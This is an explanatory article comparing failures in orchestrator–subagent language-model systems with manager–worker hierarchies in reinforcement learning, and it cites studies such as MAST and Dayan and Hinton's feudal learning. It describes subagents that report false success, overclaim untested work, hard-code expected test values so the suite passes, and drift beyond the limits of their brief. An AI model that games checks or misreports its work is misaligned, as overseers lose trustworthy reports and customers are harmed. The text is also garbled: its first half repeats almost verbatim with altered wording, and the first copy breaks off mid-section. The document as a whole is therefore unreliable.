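# Delegation failures between orchestrator and subagent language models, compared with hierarchical reinforcement learning

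## Orchestrators, subagents and the kinds of delegation failure

Many AI systems built since 2024 divide their work between language models. One model, the orchestrator, plans a task, delegates parts of it and combines the results. Other models, the subagents (some papers call them executors), each carry out a delegated part in a separate context. A delegation failure is anything that goes wrong between the orchestrator and a subagent. A subagent may report that it has finished when it hasn't, pass the tests without doing the task, or drift from its instructions. The orchestrator may then build on the result anyway. Reinforcement learning has had a similar arrangement since 1993, in which a manager learns to set goals for a worker, and some delegation failures have counterparts there.

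A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions it requests, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. The program adds each result to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before writing its next request. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent as a model using tools in a loop. Contexts have a maximum length, and most of what follows results from that limit.

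### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get an online shop's payment code ready for release. One known bug is that the refund function pays back the full list price for items bought at a discount. The code comes with a test suite, a set of small programs that call the function on sample orders and check the amount it returns. Several of these tests fail. The agent becomes an orchestrator when it hands this repair to a subagent and moves on to other work.

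The orchestrator begins by writing a brief, the instructions the subagent will work from. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. For the refund function, the brief might tell the subagent to make the function return what the customer actually paid, change nothing outside the refund file, leave the tests alone, run the suite before finishing, and list the changes. Anthropic's early orchestrators wrote much shorter briefs. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

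The subagent then starts with an almost empty context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the orchestrator passes down only the prompt it writes, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. The subagent also gets its own standing instructions, its tool definitions and usually the project's instruction file, but none of the conversation so far unless it is a "fork", which copies the conversation. Under the heading "Subagents Know Nothing", Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the manual for an agent called Hermes, gives "Fix the error" as an example of a bad brief, alongside a good one that names the file, the line, the error message and the condition that triggers it.

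The subagent may then read thirty files, try two repairs that fail and run the test suite five times. None of this enters the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator receives only the report, which is the subagent's final message. Hermes prompts the subagent to summarize in it what it did, what it found, which files it changed and what problems it met. The full record still exists outside the orchestrator's context. Claude Code, for example, streams the subagent's messages to the developer's own program, which can log them.

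After receiving the report, the orchestrator can accept the work, send it back with corrections, or run a check, meaning any test of the work that doesn't rely on the report. Here the obvious check is for the orchestrator to run the test suite itself. Hermes lets an orchestrator require a report in a fixed data format and gives the subagent one turn to correct a malformed one. If the format is still wrong, Hermes delivers the text anyway, with the status "completed" and a flag for the bad format. This validates only the report's format, not the refund function. Hermes also stops any program that a subagent left running when it finished and lists the stopped programs for the orchestrator, so the orchestrator doesn't have to trust the report's claim that a server is still up. Having another model judge the work helps only if that model knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination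 patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to see whether the output is good will rubber-stamp it.

### Why systems are built this way

Speed is the most obvious reason to use subagents. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by running three to five subagents at once and letting each use several tools in parallel.

Shorter contexts matter at least as much. A long debugging session fills the context with logs and dead ends. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page of concepts for users of its coding agent Codex, distinguishes context pollution, where useful information gets buried under noise, from context rot, where performance falls as less relevant detail piles up. A subagent keeps the noise in its own context and returns a summary. Leaving things out saves space but also creates a risk, because the subagent decides what to omit from an account of its own work.

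Another reason to delegate is to save money. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists routing work to faster, cheaper models among the reasons to delegate. Nous Research recommends a frontier model for planning and inexpensive models for the subagents, because a batch of subagents uses most of a run's tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill). Delegating is still expensive overall. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many.

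### From Magentic-One to Codex

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), an influential early design from Microsoft Research, had an orchestrator that followed the work much more closely than orchestrators do now. It directed four specialists: one for web pages, one for files, one for writing code and a plain terminal to run it. The orchestrator kept two written ledgers. The task ledger held known facts, facts still to find, guesses and the plan. The progress ledger held its answers to five questions, asked at every step: whether the request was satisfied, whether the team was going in circles, whether it was making progress, who should act next, and with what instruction. A counter went up whenever the team looped or stalled, and once it passed two, the orchestrator stopped, worked out what had gone wrong and wrote a new plan. Replacing this procedure with a simple rule for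 choosing the next speaker cut performance by 31% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants.

Magentic-One's web specialist performed one action per instruction, such as a click or a search, and returned a screenshot with a description. At the end, the orchestrator reviewed the whole transcript. By June 2025, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system was delegating entire lines of inquiry to subagents, which it could not steer once they had started. Willison (2026), writing in March about subagents in Codex, noted that coding agents in general now supported them. Claude Code runs subagents in the background to search a codebase while the main agent keeps editing.

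Orchestrators regained some control over their subagents. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the guide to a feature of its GPT-5.6 models, describes a root agent that can message its subagents, give them further work or interrupt them. Subagents can also have subagents of their own, to any depth. Codex at first delegated only when a user asked, but a later OpenAI page describes a setting, Ultra, at which ChatGPT may delegate on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* says developers can enable the whole arrangement with one switch in a request. The typical subtask has grown from a click to an afternoon of programming, and the orchestrator now sees only a message about it instead of a transcript.

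### What can happen to the refund function

Seven outcomes are worth telling apart, besides the happy one.

| Outcome | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Honest failure | The subagent can't find the fault and reports that the tests still fail. |
| Honest mistake | The subagent repairs the function, runs the suite, sees it pass and reports exactly that. Refunds in yen, which no test covers, come out wrong. |
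| False success | Two tests still fail. The subagent reports that the repair is complete. |
| Test gaming | The subagent writes the amounts the tests expect straight into the function. The suite passes and real customers get the wrong money. |
| Instruction drift | The subagent starts on the fault, goes on to tidy the code around it and ends by rewriting the payment module, which the brief had put off limits. |
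| Bad brief | The orchestrator wrote that refunds should include postage, which the shop doesn't refund. The subagent does as instructed. |
| Good result wrongly rejected | The repair is right. The orchestrator decides that it is wrong and throws it away. |

Three of these failures need exact definitions because the rest of the subject depends on them. False success is a report that a task is complete when the evidence shows it is not. Test gaming is satisfying a check without accomplishing what the check was meant to measure. Instruction drift is a growing departure from the brief's goal or limits during a subtask. False success is a mismatch between the report and the evidence, test gaming between the work and the purpose of the check, and instruction drift between the work and the brief. Because these mismatches are different, the failures can occur together, and a single bad run often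 involves two of them.

A subagent overclaims when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do, whether or not the result is correct. For example, it might report that all tests pass without ever running the suite. If the function is still broken, the report is also a false success. If the repair happens to be right, it is not a false success, because the task is complete, but the subagent has still overclaimed. An orchestrator that only runs the suite will never notice the overclaiming, and may learn to rely on a subagent that was lucky.

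Whether a report is a false success or an honest mistake depends on which evidence counts. The yen refunds eventually show that the task was incomplete, and a grader who looks only at the final state of the code would mark the report false. It seems fairer, and more useful for deciding what to fix, to judge the report by the subagent's own record and any check the brief named. By that standard, the yen case is an honest mistake if nobody mentioned yen, and a false success if the brief asked for a test on a yen order and the subagent skipped it. Not all published studies use this standard, which is one reason their rates are hard to compare.

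Test gaming is easy to confuse with a repair that is too narrow, since both pass the suite and fail in the shop. Running the function on a new discounted order of a kind the suite covers, but with different prices, tells them apart. The narrow repair gets it right and fails only on kinds of order nobody tested, while the gamed one gets it wrong because the subagent fitted it to the numbers in the tests. A subagent that hard-codes the amounts and says so in its report has still gamed the suite, but it hasn't reported a false success, and an orchestrator that reads the report can act on it.

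A subagent that edits a test breaks a limit if the brief said to leave the tests alone. This is true even if the test demanded the wrong amount, in which case correcting it serves the purpose of the suite and isn't gaming. The subagent should have stopped and told the orchestrator. One such breach at the start is disobedience. It becomes drift when the departures accumulate, each looking reasonable beside the one before. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the setup guide that accompanies the concepts page of the same name, advises instructions that keep an agent "from drifting into adjacent work". If the brief had said only "clean up the refund code", a rewritten payment module would be hard to call drift, and the brief would be partly to blame.

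Failures by the orchestrator, such as rejecting a subagent's correct work, get too little attention. In a run from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of orchestrators and executors in AI search, the executor correctly gave 2016 as the publication year of the fantasy novel *A Gathering of Shadows*. The orchestrator recalled 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong," even though its instructions described the executor as a specialist in factual questions. The orchestrator in the refund example makes the same mistake when an unreliable test fails at random and it orders a second repair of code that was already correct.

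None of these definitions requires an intent to deceive. One applies them by comparing the brief, the report, the work and the result of the check. A subagent that assumed the tests were the complete specification might write the same hard-coded function as one that had learned in training that passing tests earns reward. Likewise, "honest" in the table describes a report that matches the record. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies what goes wrong when users delegate to agents, also mostly defines failures without reference to intent. Its "execution misrepresentation" is any mismatch between what an agent reports doing and what it did, and its "unauthorized task scope expansion" is close to the drift described here but needn't be gradual. Its closest category to test gaming is "deceptive optimization", a less apt name because the definition requires only apparent success that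 doesn't fulfil the underlying objective. Intent may matter a great deal for predicting what a model will do next, but one can't determine it from a log.

### A first measurement

Cemri, Pan and colleagues, mostly at UC Berkeley, made the first large count of failures in multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected 1,642 traces, or complete logs of runs, from seven open-source frameworks and sorted the failures into a taxonomy called MAST.

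To build the categories from the logs, six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading traces, 150 in all, from five of the frameworks. They noted whatever went wrong until new traces stopped showing new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. OpenAI's o1 model, given the definitions and some worked examples, labelled the full collection.

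| Category | Share of labelled failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design, including specification | 44.2% | Repeating steps 15.7%; not recognising when the task is over 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the assigned role 1.5% |
| Coordination between agents | 32.35% | Actions that don't match the stated reasoning 13.2%; task derailment 7.4%; failing to ask for clarification 6.8%; resetting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
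| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification 9.1%; missing or incomplete verification 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

The fourteen figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures found, not the chances that a run will fail in each way. The overall failure rate for runs ranged from 41% to 86.7% across systems tested on different benchmarks.

I would not lean hard on the decimals.

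## Orchestrators, subagents and the kinds of delegation failure

Many AI systems built since 2024 divide their work between language models. One model, the orchestrator, plans a task, delegates parts of it and combines the results. Other models, the subagents (some papers call them executors), each carry out a delegated part in a separate context. A delegation failure is anything that goes wrong between the orchestrator and a subagent. A subagent may report that it has finished when it hasn't, pass the tests without doing the task, or depart from its instructions, and the orchestrator may build on the result anyway. Reinforcement learning has had a similar arrangement since 1993, in which a manager learns to set goals for a worker, and some delegation failures between language models have counterparts there.

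A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions it requests, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. The program adds the output of each action to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before writing its next request. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent as a model using tools in a loop. Contexts have a maximum length, and much of what follows results from that limit.

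### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get an online shop's payment code ready for release. The refund function has a known fault: when a customer returns something bought at a discount, it refunds the full list price. The code comes with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the function on sample orders and check that it refunds the right amount. Several of these tests fail. The agent decides to give this repair to a subagent and work on other things, which makes it an orchestrator.

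The orchestrator begins by writing a brief, the instructions the subagent will work from. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. For the refund function, the orchestrator might tell the subagent to make the function return what the customer actually paid, change nothing outside the refund file, leave the tests alone, run the suite before finishing, and list the changes. Anthropic's early orchestrators wrote much shorter briefs. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

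The subagent then starts with an almost empty context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the orchestrator passes down only the prompt it writes, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. The subagent also gets its own standing instructions, its tool definitions and usually the project's instruction file, but none of the conversation so far, unless it is a "fork", which copies the conversation. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the manual for the Hermes agent, makes the same point under the heading "Subagents Know Nothing" and gives "Fix the error" as an example of a bad brief. The good version names the file, the line, the error message and the condition that triggers the error.

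The subagent may then read thirty files, try two repairs that fail and run the test suite five times. The orchestrator receives only the report, which is the subagent's final message. Hermes asks the subagent to summarize what it did, what it found, which files it changed and what problems it met. The full record still exists outside the orchestrator's context. Claude Code, for example, streams the subagent's messages to the developer's own program, which can log them.

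Once it has the report, the orchestrator can accept the work, send it back with corrections, or run a check, meaning any test of the work that doesn't rely on the report. Here the obvious check is for the orchestrator to run the test suite itself. Hermes lets an orchestrator require a report in a fixed data format and gives the subagent one turn to correct a malformed report. If the format is still wrong, Hermes delivers the text anyway, with the status "completed" and a flag for the bad format. This tests the format of the report, not whether the refund function works. Hermes also stops any program that a subagent left running without handing it over, and gives the orchestrator the names of the stopped programs, so the orchestrator doesn't have to trust the report about whether a server is still running. Asking another model to judge the work helps only if that model knows what to look for.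 Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to see whether the output is good will rubber-stamp it.

### Why developers build systems this way

The most obvious reason to use subagents is speed. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by running three to five subagents at once and letting each use several tools in parallel.

Shorter contexts matter at least as much. A long debugging session fills the context with logs and dead ends. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page of concepts for users of its coding agent Codex, distinguishes context pollution, where useful information gets buried under noise, from context rot, where performance falls as less relevant detail accumulates. A subagent keeps the logs and dead ends in its own context and returns a summary. This saves space because the summary omits things, but it also creates a risk,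 because the subagent chooses what to omit about its own work.

Cost is another reason to delegate. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists routing work to faster, cheaper models as a benefit of subagents. Nous Research recommends a frontier model for planning and inexpensive models for the subagents, because a batch of subagents uses most of a run's tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill). Delegating still isn't cheap overall. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many.

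### From Magentic-One to Codex

In an early design from Microsoft Research, the orchestrator supervised the work much more closely than in later ones. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) put an orchestrator in charge of four specialists: one for web pages, one for files, one for writing code and a plain terminal to run it. The orchestrator kept two written ledgers. The task ledger held known facts, facts still to find, guesses and the plan. The progress ledger held answers, updated at every step, to five questions: whether the request was satisfied, whether the team was going in circles, whether it was making progress, who should act next, and with what instruction. A counter went up whenever the team looped or stalled, and once it passed two, the orchestrator stopped, worked out what had gone wrong and wrote a new plan. Replacing this procedure with a simple rule for choosing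 the next speaker cut performance by 31% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants.

Magentic-One's web specialist performed one action per instruction, a click or a search, and returned a screenshot with a description. At the end, the orchestrator reviewed the whole transcript. By June 2025, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system delegated entire lines of inquiry to subagents and could not steer them once they had started. In March 2026, Willison (2026) wrote about subagents in Codex and noted that coding agents in general now supported the pattern. Claude Code runs subagents in the background to search a codebase while the main agent keeps editing.

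Orchestrators regained some control over their subagents. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the guide to a feature of its GPT-5.6 models, describes a root agent that can message its subagents, give them further work or interrupt them. Subagents can have subagents of their own, with no fixed limit on depth. Delegation also became easier to start. Codex at first delegated only when a user asked, but a later page from OpenAI describes a setting, Ultra, at which ChatGPT may delegate on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a single switch that a developer can use to turn on multi-agent delegation in a request. A single delegated task has grown from a click to something like an hour's work, and the orchestrator now sees a message about that work instead of a transcript.

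### What can happen to the refund function

Seven outcomes are worth telling apart, besides the happy one.

| Outcome | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Honest failure | The subagent can't find the fault and reports that the tests still fail. |
| Honest mistake | The subagent repairs the function, runs the suite, sees it pass and reports exactly that. Refunds in yen, which no test covers, come out wrong. |
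| False success | Two tests still fail. The subagent reports that the repair is complete. |
| Test gaming | The subagent writes the amounts the tests expect straight into the function. The suite passes and real customers get the wrong money. |
| Instruction drift | The subagent starts on the fault, goes on to tidy the code around it and ends by rewriting the payment module, which the brief had put off limits. |
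| Bad brief | The orchestrator wrote that refunds should include postage, which the shop doesn't refund. The subagent does as instructed. |
| Good result wrongly rejected | The repair is right. The orchestrator decides that it is wrong and throws it away. |

False success is a report that a task is complete when the evidence shows it is not. Test gaming is satisfying a check by means that do not accomplish what the check was meant to measure. Instruction drift is a growing departure from the brief's goal or limits during a subtask. The first is a mismatch between the report and the evidence, the second between the work and the purpose of the check, and the third between the work and the brief, so a single run can show more than one of them.

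A subagent overclaims when it reports work that, according to its own record, it did not do, whether or not the result is correct. For example, it might report that all tests pass without ever running the suite. This is also false success if the function is still broken, but not if the repair happens to be right, because the task is then complete. When the repair is right, an orchestrator that only runs the suite will not detect the overclaiming, and may keep relying on a subagent that was lucky.

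The line between false success and an honest mistake depends on which evidence counts. The yen refunds eventually show that the task was incomplete, and a grader who looks only at the final code would mark the report false. It seems fairer, and more useful for working out what to repair, to count the evidence in the subagent's own record and any check specified in the brief. By that standard, the yen case is an honest mistake if nobody mentioned yen, and a false success if the brief required a test on a yen order and the subagent skipped it.

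Test gaming is easy to confuse with a repair that is too narrow, since both pass the test suite and fail in the shop. A new discounted order of a kind the suite covers, but with different prices, distinguishes them. The narrow repair handles that order correctly and fails only on kinds of order the suite doesn't cover. The gamed repair fails on it because the subagent fitted the code to the particular numbers in the tests. A subagent that hard-codes the amounts and says so in its report has still gamed the suite, but it hasn't reported a false success, and an orchestrator that reads the report can act on it.

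If a test checks for the wrong amount, a subagent that corrects it serves the suite's purpose and isn't gaming. But the brief said to leave the tests alone, so the edit breaks a limit, and the subagent should have stopped and told the orchestrator. One such breach at the start is disobedience. It becomes drift when departures accumulate, each looking reasonable beside the one before. OpenAI's setup guide *Subagents* recommends instructions that keep an agent "from drifting into adjacent work". If the brief had asked only for a clean-up of the refund code, without setting limits, a rewritten payment module would be hard to call drift, and the brief would be partly to blame.

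Orchestrators can also fail by rejecting correct work. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of orchestrators and executors in AI search, includes a run in which the executor correctly gave 2016 as the publication year of the fantasy novel *A Gathering of Shadows*. The orchestrator recalled 2022 and concluded "Subagent is wrong," even though its instructions described the executor as a specialist in factual questions. In the refund example, the same failure occurs when an unreliable test fails at random and the orchestrator orders a second repair of code that was already correct.

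None of these definitions requires an intent to deceive. Applying them means comparing the brief, the report, the work and the result of the check. A subagent that mistook the tests for the complete specification might write the same hard-coded function as one that had learned in training that passing tests earns reward. Likewise, "honest" in the table describes a report that matches the record. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies delegation failures from the user's side, also mostly leaves intent out of its definitions. Its "execution misrepresentation" is any mismatch between what an agent reports doing and what it did. Its "unauthorized task scope expansion" is close to the drift described here, but doesn't have to be gradual. It calls a category close to test gaming "deceptive optimization". That name fits less well, because the definition requires only that the agent exploit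 the task or its environment for an apparent success that misses the real objective. Intent may matter a great deal for predicting what a model will do next, but it can't be determined from a log.

### A first measurement

Cemri, Pan and colleagues, mostly at UC Berkeley, made the first large count of failures in multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They gathered 1,642 traces (complete logs of runs) from seven open-source frameworks and sorted the failures into a taxonomy called MAST.

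Six experts developed the categories by reading 150 traces from five of the frameworks, each spending more than 20 hours, and noting whatever went wrong until new traces showed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. OpenAI's o1 model, given the definitions and some worked examples, labelled the full collection.

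| Category | Share of labelled failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design, including specification | 44.2% | Repeating steps 15.7%; not recognising when the task is over 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the assigned role 1.5% |
| Coordination between agents | 32.35% | Actions that don't match the stated reasoning 13.2%; task derailment 7.4%; failing to ask for clarification 6.8%; resetting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
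| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification 9.1%; missing or incomplete verification 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

The fourteen figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures found, not the chances that a run will fail in a given way. The failure rate for whole runs ranged from 41% to 86.7% across systems tested on different benchmarks.

The decimals in these figures mean little because o1's labels were unreliable. On held-out traces, about one in six disagreed with the experts' labels, and o1 missed nearly a quarter of the failures the experts had marked. The sample also extends beyond orchestrators and subagents. Only 285 of the traces come from the four frameworks, including Magentic-One, in which a central agent hands work to specialists. The rest come from ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate the departments of a software company, and from AG2, a toolkit for conversations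 between agents, which the study ran mostly on mathematics.

The models are also old. They include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, for 200 traces, the small CodeLlama 7B, whereas the sample request in OpenAI's announcement of its Agents API names GPT-6 Astra. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o produced 39% fewer system-design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If swapping one model for a contemporary changes the largest category that much, there is no good reason to expect the 2025 shares to hold for the models of late 2026. Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models will be enough, and they have some evidence. With GPT-4o unchanged, adding a step that compared ChatDev's programs with the overall objective raised task success by 15.6%. This shows that design matters for a given model, but not which failures a much stronger model would still make. The list of failure modes will probably stay accurate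 for longer than the percentages.

Some of the modes match the outcomes above quite well. Task derailment is close to instruction drift, and ignoring another agent's input includes wrongly rejecting a good result. A bad brief has no mode of its own, but it can cause harm when a subagent fails to ask for clarification. Subagents can also fail to pass information upwards. In one trace, a subagent in charge of a phone app knew what format the username needed but never told its supervisor, the supervisor never asked, and the logins kept failing. The verification modes describe how a false success gets accepted. ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review but broke the rules of chess. By the definitions used here, that looks like an honest mistake that a weak check missed, since nothing suggests that the agents had tailored the program to satisfy the compiler. Fourney and colleagues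 found the same weakness in Magentic-One itself. When they had GPT-4o analyse the logs, the most common problem it found was repeating steps that weren't working, and the second most common was marking a task complete without thorough validation.

MAST has no mode specifically for false success or test gaming. Part of the reason may be that the annotators labelled what a log showed going wrong, and a gamed test suite appears in a log as a pass. For 700 of the traces, no person had judged whether the finished program worked, so a run could end in a confident but false report and nothing in the record would mark it as a failure.

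## Managers and workers in reinforcement learning

A subagent starts with written instructions and a language model's knowledge of what they mean. A learner in reinforcement learning usually starts with neither. It tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to make the numbers larger. At every step it observes a state, such as its position in a maze, and chooses an action, such as a move north. The environment returns a new state and a reward, which is the number. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities for each state. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

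V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E stands for the expected total, r₁ is the reward for the next action, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward in a maze is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. For a learner that takes the shortest route, a cell one move from the goal has a value of 1, a cell two moves away has a value of 0.9, and a cell twenty moves away has a value of about 0.14.

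Q-learning, a standard method, stores a Q value for every action in every state. The Q value estimates the total reward that follows if the learner takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each move, the learner shifts this estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted Q value of the best action in the new state. In a maze, it therefore learns about the last move before the goal first, and about the move before that only on a later visit.

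### Why researchers split learners into levels

In a large maze this takes a long time, and it can't begin until the learner has reached the goal by chance at least once. Adding an upper level helps with both problems. A level that chooses between regions has far fewer decisions to learn about than one that chooses single moves, so credit for a reward reaches the early decisions sooner. It can also send the learner to a distant region instead of waiting for it to wander there. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, adds that a skill learned for one task can be reused in another.

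In principle, single actions are always enough to express the best possible policy. A hierarchy can help a learner find good behaviour sooner, but it may put the best behaviour out of reach. A robot with a fixed skill for opening doors doesn't have to relearn the motor control, but it can't open a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. Learning how to divide a task can also take more experience than learning to solve it whole. Language-model orchestrators seem to avoid most of this extra learning, presumably because their training text contains many examples of people dividing up work.

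### Feudal reinforcement learning

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a strict hierarchy of Q-learners. Each manager sets tasks for a worker on the level below and rewards or punishes it. That worker may also manage another worker, and only the lowest level acts in the world. A worker treats its current command as part of the state and learns what the command means only from what its manager rewards.

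Under the first principle, reward hiding, a manager rewards a worker only for meeting its subgoal. Suppose the goal of a maze lies to the north and a manager mistakenly orders its worker east. The manager rewards the worker for going east, even though this takes the agent away from the goal. If the worker instead goes north and reaches the goal, it gets no reward, even though the larger task has succeeded.

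The manager withholds the reward in the second case to keep its commands reliable. A worker rewarded for lucky disobedience would learn that "east" sometimes means north. Because the reward depends only on the subgoal, a worker also learns as much from a bad order as from a good one. Dayan and Hinton point out that the lower levels can become competent before the top level has ever reached its goal.

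In the refund example, an orchestrator wrongly told a subagent to refund postage. Reward hiding would give the subagent full reward for refunding the postage and none for leaving it out without saying so. The orchestrator made the mistake and would have to learn from it.

The second principle, information hiding, limits the information available to each level. A worker has no access to the task its manager was given, and the manager receives no record of how the worker carried out a command. The manager also observes the world only in as much detail as its own choices require. For example, a manager that chooses between quarters of a maze observes only which quarter the agent is in. Subagents have similar limits, since they usually start without the orchestrator's conversation and return a message without the full record of their work.

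However, Dayan and Hinton's managers have information that an orchestrator may lack about what counts as completing the tasks they set and, in some measure, how much effort the work actually took. In the maze, a manager can check whether a task is done without a report from the worker, because it can read the agent's region directly from the state. The worker can't report a false success because it has no channel for telling its manager anything.

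Hiding information has disadvantages too. Dayan and Hinton accept that a worker could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the task one level up. But if every worker had all that information, each would face a problem as large as the whole. They worry more about what a manager's coarse view leaves out. A manager that sees only the quarter can't distinguish a worker beside the exit from one trapped behind a wall, although the two will fare very differently. They warn that such gaps can make a problem insoluble at the higher levels.

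### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton tested the design on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They split the grid into quarters, then split each quarter the same way down to single squares, with a manager for each block. A manager at a middle level could order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring block, or a search for the goal inside the current block. The top manager could only order a search, and the lowest level could only move. Each command became part of the state for the level below, which then chose its own command, until the lowest level took one step. A manager got control back only when the agent's position changed at that manager's level of detail.

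A manager updated its Q values only if every level below had done what it was told. If the manager ordered east and the agent ended up north, the manager learned nothing from the outcome, however good it was. Dayan and Hinton wanted managers to learn only from the "honest labour" of their subordinates. Without this rule, a manager could come to value an order because of something a disobedient worker did. To learn in the same way, an orchestrator would first have to establish whether its subagent followed the brief, information that was readily available in the maze. The system also needed a time-out, since a worker might receive an impossible order, such as to find the goal in a block that didn't contain it.

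Ordinary Q-learning did better at first because the hierarchy wasted many early moves on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong blocks. After that, the hierarchy learned to reach the goal much more quickly, because it could decide that the goal lay in another part of the maze and go straight there. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the hierarchy was again slow at first because it kept searching the old location, but it then explored efficiently because its workers had already learned to navigate the maze. Tests on mazes of different sizes suggested that the hierarchy overtook Q-learning sooner as the task became more complex.

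Dayan and Hinton did little to tune the learning parameters and advise care in interpreting the results, so the order of events is better evidence than the size of the gap. The division into blocks also left some faults in the finished policy. On one square of the smaller maze used for illustration, the system tended to go north when south was better.

A manager in this design has one active worker at a time, whereas an orchestrator often runs several subagents at once. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) gave one manager several workers that acted simultaneously, each with its own observations. In one task, only the manager could see which landmark each worker should reach, but it couldn't move, so it sent each worker a message naming a landmark. Each worker earned more reward the closer it got to the named landmark, even if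 it was the wrong one. Only the manager's reward depended on the true targets.

With ten workers and six landmarks, this system scored −8.96 per episode, where a score nearer zero means the workers stayed closer to their true targets. MADDPG, a method in which all the agents shared the task reward, scored −19.80, slightly worse than the −18.95 for simply walking to the middle of the landmarks. With one worker and three landmarks, the two methods scored almost the same, so the advantage appeared only as the task grew.

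This result depended on how often the manager could change its order, as well as on reward hiding. In a version with one worker and twelve landmarks, the advantage over MADDPG disappeared when the manager could change its order at every step. Workers needed time to carry out one order before the next arrived.

### Options

Feudal learning specifies who pays whom. An option specifies only the subtask: where it can start, how it proceeds and when it stops. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

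- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option can start.
- π is the policy the option follows while it runs.
- β, the termination condition, gives the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches.

Their example, an option for opening a door, can start in any state where there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and its termination condition is met when the door is open. An upper-level policy chooses an option, lets it run until it stops, and then chooses another. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step. The definition doesn't require a subgoal, but designers often supply one through a pseudo-reward, a reward within the subtask that represents success at it.

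Sutton and colleagues showed the benefit on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They gave the planner two options in each room, one for walking to each exit, and calculated the value of every cell in repeated rounds. When the goal was in a hallway and the planner used single moves, correct values spread outwards by one cell per round. With the hallway options, correct values covered the whole map in two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not completely solve the problem because they all ended in hallways. Adding the single moves back solved it, with values close to correct everywhere by the fourth round. An orchestrator limited to a fixed set of specialists could have the same trouble with a task that falls between their specialities.

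An option can also stop without succeeding. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot that docks with its battery charger, using a policy that works only while the charger is in sight. The option ends when the robot docks or loses sight of the charger. Other options time out, and an upper level can interrupt one that is still running. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on robots, concludes that termination alone does not show that an option had its intended effect. The upper level has to check the state in which the option stopped, which a reinforcement learner observes anyway.

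### FeUdal Networks and the softer rule

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) adapted the feudal design to neural networks that play Atari games from the screen. The manager learns its own compressed description of the game's state, instead of having the game divided into blocks for it, and sets a direction in which that description should change. The worker chooses the individual actions and earns a reward for following the manager. This reward is the cosine similarity between the manager's direction and the actual change, averaged over the last ten steps. The similarity is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The manager learns from the game's reward alone.

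A strictly feudal worker would learn only from the reward for following. Vezhnevets and colleagues kept the game's reward as well and trained the worker to maximise

R + αRᴵ

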